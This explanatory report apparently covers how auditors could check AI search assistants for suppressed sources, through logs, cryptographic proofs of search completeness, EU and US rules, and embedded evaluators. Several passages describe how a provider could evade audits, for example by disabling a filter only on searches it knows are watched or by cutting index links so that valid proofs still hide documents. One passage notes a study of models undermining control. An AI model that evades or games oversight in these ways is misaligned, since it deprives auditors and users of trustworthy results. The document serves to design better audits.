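The wording of the notice matters just as much for the migraine question. A careful reader can tell which way to correct for the missing studies if the notice states that a rule removed three reports of harm, but not if it states only that three studies are missing.

Logs could reveal more than notices, but they raise a stronger privacy objection. People ask assistants about illnesses and debts, and an assistant may include stored details about the user in its searches. A provider could limit the harm by keeping full logs only for test accounts that auditors run. But the provider would then know which searches the auditors were watching and could switch a rule off for those searches.

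### Proving that a search is complete

Readers can trust a log only as much as they trust the company that wrote it. Pang and Mouratidis (2008), in *Authenticating the Query Results of Text Search Engines*, designed a search engine that sends a mathematical proof with each list of results. In one of their examples, an attacker removes a patent from the results of a patent search so that competitors won't find it.

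The proof relies on a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data. Finding different data with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. A *hash tree* combines many fingerprints into one. For four documents with hashes h₁ to h₄, it is

root = h( h(h₁ | h₂) | h(h₃ | h₄) )

where the bar means joining two values together. The owner of the collection signs the root. Changing or removing any document would change the root, so the signature fixes the contents. To check that document 1 belongs to the collection, a user needs only the document, h₂, the combined hash of documents 3 and 4, and the signed root. For a million documents, about 20 hashes are enough.

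To prove that a list of results is complete, a search engine also has to show that it left out no document that should have been included. For each word, the engine keeps a list of the documents that contain it, sorted by the word's weight in each document, highest first. A document's score for a query is the sum of its weights for the query's words, with rare words counting for more. Pang and Mouratidis call a result correct if the documents are in order of score and no excluded document scores higher than the last one included.

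They illustrate this with a search for the two best matches to "sleeps in the dark". The engine reads down the lists for the four words and finds that document 6 scores 0.750 and document 5 scores 0.416. The next unread entries in the four lists add up to 0.331. Since each list is in descending order of weight, no document the engine hasn't reached can score more than that, so it can stop. It sends the user the entries it read, the entries where it stopped and the hashes needed to check them. The user recalculates the scores and compares the hashes with the signed roots. If the engine had skipped a document, the hashes wouldn't match the roots.

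Pang and Mouratidis tested this on 172,961 newspaper articles. For three-word queries with 20 results, their best method took less than 50 milliseconds to search and 10 to check, and the proof was just over a kilobyte.

The method needs an owner whom users trust to build the index and a separate company to run the search. With an AI assistant, the provider under suspicion may do both. *Verifying Search Results Over Web Collections* (2012) proposes a trusted crawler that signs the pages it visits, so that users can check for missing pages without trusting the search engine. This would help with AI search only if someone independent ran the crawler. Users would also need to know the ranking rule to recalculate scores. Pang and Mouratidis left more elaborate rules, such as those based on links between pages, for later work.

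### Proofs for AI search, and their cost

Providers don't want to reveal their indexes, but a *zero-knowledge proof* can show that they ran a search correctly without revealing the private data behind it. AI search often compares embeddings, and in *V3DB*, Qiu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply such proofs to a database of them. The provider publishes a fingerprint, or commitment, of each version of its index and has to prove a search only when somebody challenges it. They list "suppressing unfavourable items about a sponsor" among the reasons a provider might cheat. They rule out publishing the index because it may contain licensed or private material.

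In *Atlas*, Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues (2026) made such proofs much faster. Their system works with a common search method that links each embedding to others near it and follows those links to find matches. They ran their main tests on a 96-core server.

| Search that Atlas proved | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million embeddings of 128 numbers each | 0.80 s | 0.04 s |
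| 100 million embeddings of 128 numbers each | 1.98 s | 0.07 s |
| 1 million embeddings of 960 numbers each | 36.7 s | 1.94 s |
| Document search in a question-answering system | 13.3 s | Not reported |
| The same system with compressed embeddings | 4.3 s | Not reported |

Making the index 100 times larger multiplied the cost by only about 2.5, but longer embeddings were expensive. Compressing the embeddings in the question-answering system lowered answer quality by 3.5 to 6.1 points on a 100-point scale.

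ChatGPT wrote about four queries per question in Chen and Koudas's tests. At two seconds per proof, proving every search would take about eight seconds of a large server's time for each answer. Spot checks would take far less computing time. If a provider tampers with 1% of its searches, 300 random challenges have a 95% chance of catching it at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95), and those proofs take about ten minutes in total.

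Spot checks work only if the provider can't tell in advance which searches an auditor will challenge. V3DB can't force a provider to produce a proof, so the auditor should count a refusal as a failed check. A rule that suppresses three migraine studies would affect far fewer than 1% of all searches, so the auditor should challenge searches on the suspected topic instead of a random sample.

### What a valid proof can miss

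The proofs for embeddings guarantee less than Pang and Mouratidis's method. They show that the provider ran the stated search method on the committed index, but that search method is approximate. In the first three rows of the table, Avramov and colleagues chose settings that found the best match for more than 90% of queries. With those settings, the search could miss the best match for almost one query in ten and still come with a valid proof.

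Atlas also doesn't check how the provider built the index, though its designers say other techniques could. A provider might store the three migraine studies in the committed index but leave out every link that leads to them, so no search would find them.

A provider could cheat more simply by removing the studies before committing to the index. A correct search would then return seven. Pang and Mouratidis prove that a word is absent from a document by showing two adjacent entries in an alphabetical list that the word would fall between. A provider could do the same with a sorted list of web addresses to prove to a publisher whether a given page is in the index. This is only a partial remedy, because the person checking must already know about the page.

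A slanted ranking rule also passes verification. If the model that produces the embeddings places reports of harm far from questions about safety, those reports will rank low, and the proof will confirm that the ranking followed the rule. V3DB and Atlas start with a finished query and end with a list of results, so they don't cover how the assistant worded its search or any filter or instruction applied afterwards. Avramov and colleagues suggest adding proofs that a particular model produced the answer, but these wouldn't show that the model treats sources fairly.

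### Spam and trade secrets

Providers can reasonably object that publishing a ranking rule would help spammers climb the rankings. The objection is strongest for the signals a spam filter uses and weaker for the list of sites the filter has removed, because spammers can already search for their own pages and see that they are missing.

In principle, a provider could also commit to a secret ranking rule and prove that it used the same rule for every search, without revealing the rule to spammers or competitors. But the rule might penalize one newspaper, so someone would still have to read it in confidence.

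### European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Google Search has been on the list of these services since 2023. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission added ChatGPT, which had reported 159 million users, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*.

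It had been unclear whether a service that writes answers instead of listing links counts as a search engine under the Act. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued in February that it does. The Commission agreed and designated ChatGPT a search engine, partly because ChatGPT searches the web to answer questions, as EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU* explains. It also designated Reddit and Roblox under the Act that day, but not Perplexity or Claude. Grok already faces an investigation under the Act, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026).

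PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to comply with the new duties, so they did not yet apply in early December. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

Article 27, the Act's plainest rule on ranking, requires online platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations, but it doesn't mention search engines. The largest search engines do have to assess the risks their algorithms pose to elections, public debate and public health, and pay for a yearly independent audit. Under Article 40, regulators can demand an explanation of how the algorithms work, and approved researchers can request internal data to study these risks. A company can object that a request would expose trade secrets, but it has to propose an alternative.

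Article 40 is probably an outside researcher's best legal route to a provider's retrieval logs. It may not cover an operator's domain list, because the Commission designated ChatGPT, not every product that other companies build on OpenAI's models. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect the Commission's supervision to settle many open questions over the coming months.

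### US federal purchasing rules

The US federal government has set disclosure rules for the language models it buys. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) directs agencies to put two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, into new contracts. The second bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's output unless they are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". That wording may allow a deliberate slant if users can easily discover it.

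Under the memo, agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or system, user guides and a way to report bad outputs. If an agency thinks the planned use calls for it, it can also request system prompts and information about content filters, features that cite sources and any changes the vendor made to comply with a foreign government's rules. Information about those changes could reveal censorship carried over from another country. The memo doesn't mention domain lists, search indexes or retrieval logs, and it advises agencies not to demand sensitive technical data where they can avoid it.

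Vendors make their disclosures to the agency, not the public. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the rules don't ban any particular model. Lawfare objects that vendors can evaluate themselves and that existing contracts are exempt, though the memo asks agencies to amend those contracts where practicable. The rules lapse on December 11, 2027 unless the budget office extends them.

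### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An evaluator who works inside a company could read a secret ranking rule without publishing it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. The team will assess Anthropic's safety practices and the risks of its models. That access would probably let the team find out how Claude's search selects sources, but the announcement doesn't give this as a purpose.

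Anthropic can also have METR redact information from what it publishes, including customer data and model architecture, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Operators are Anthropic's customers, so their lists of blocked domains might well count as customer data.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the ground that it could help other AI developers. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe what was missing. A provider could easily use the same reasoning to withhold details of its search index.

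OpenAI followed in November with four outside assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists their subjects as alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work by six people on whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them aligned or under control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception and manipulation. None of these stated aims covers which sources a model may search, though an assessor might come across a source rule while studying manipulation.

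The access is also narrower than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the program falls far short. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement doesn't meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

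Inside access would work well with a committed index. An evaluator could read the ranking rule and the filters, check the index for pages that ought to be there, and run the same searches with each filter on and off. The provider would then commit to the version the evaluator had inspected. Later spot checks could show whether the provider was still using that version, and any change would require a new commitment, which the evaluator could ask to inspect.
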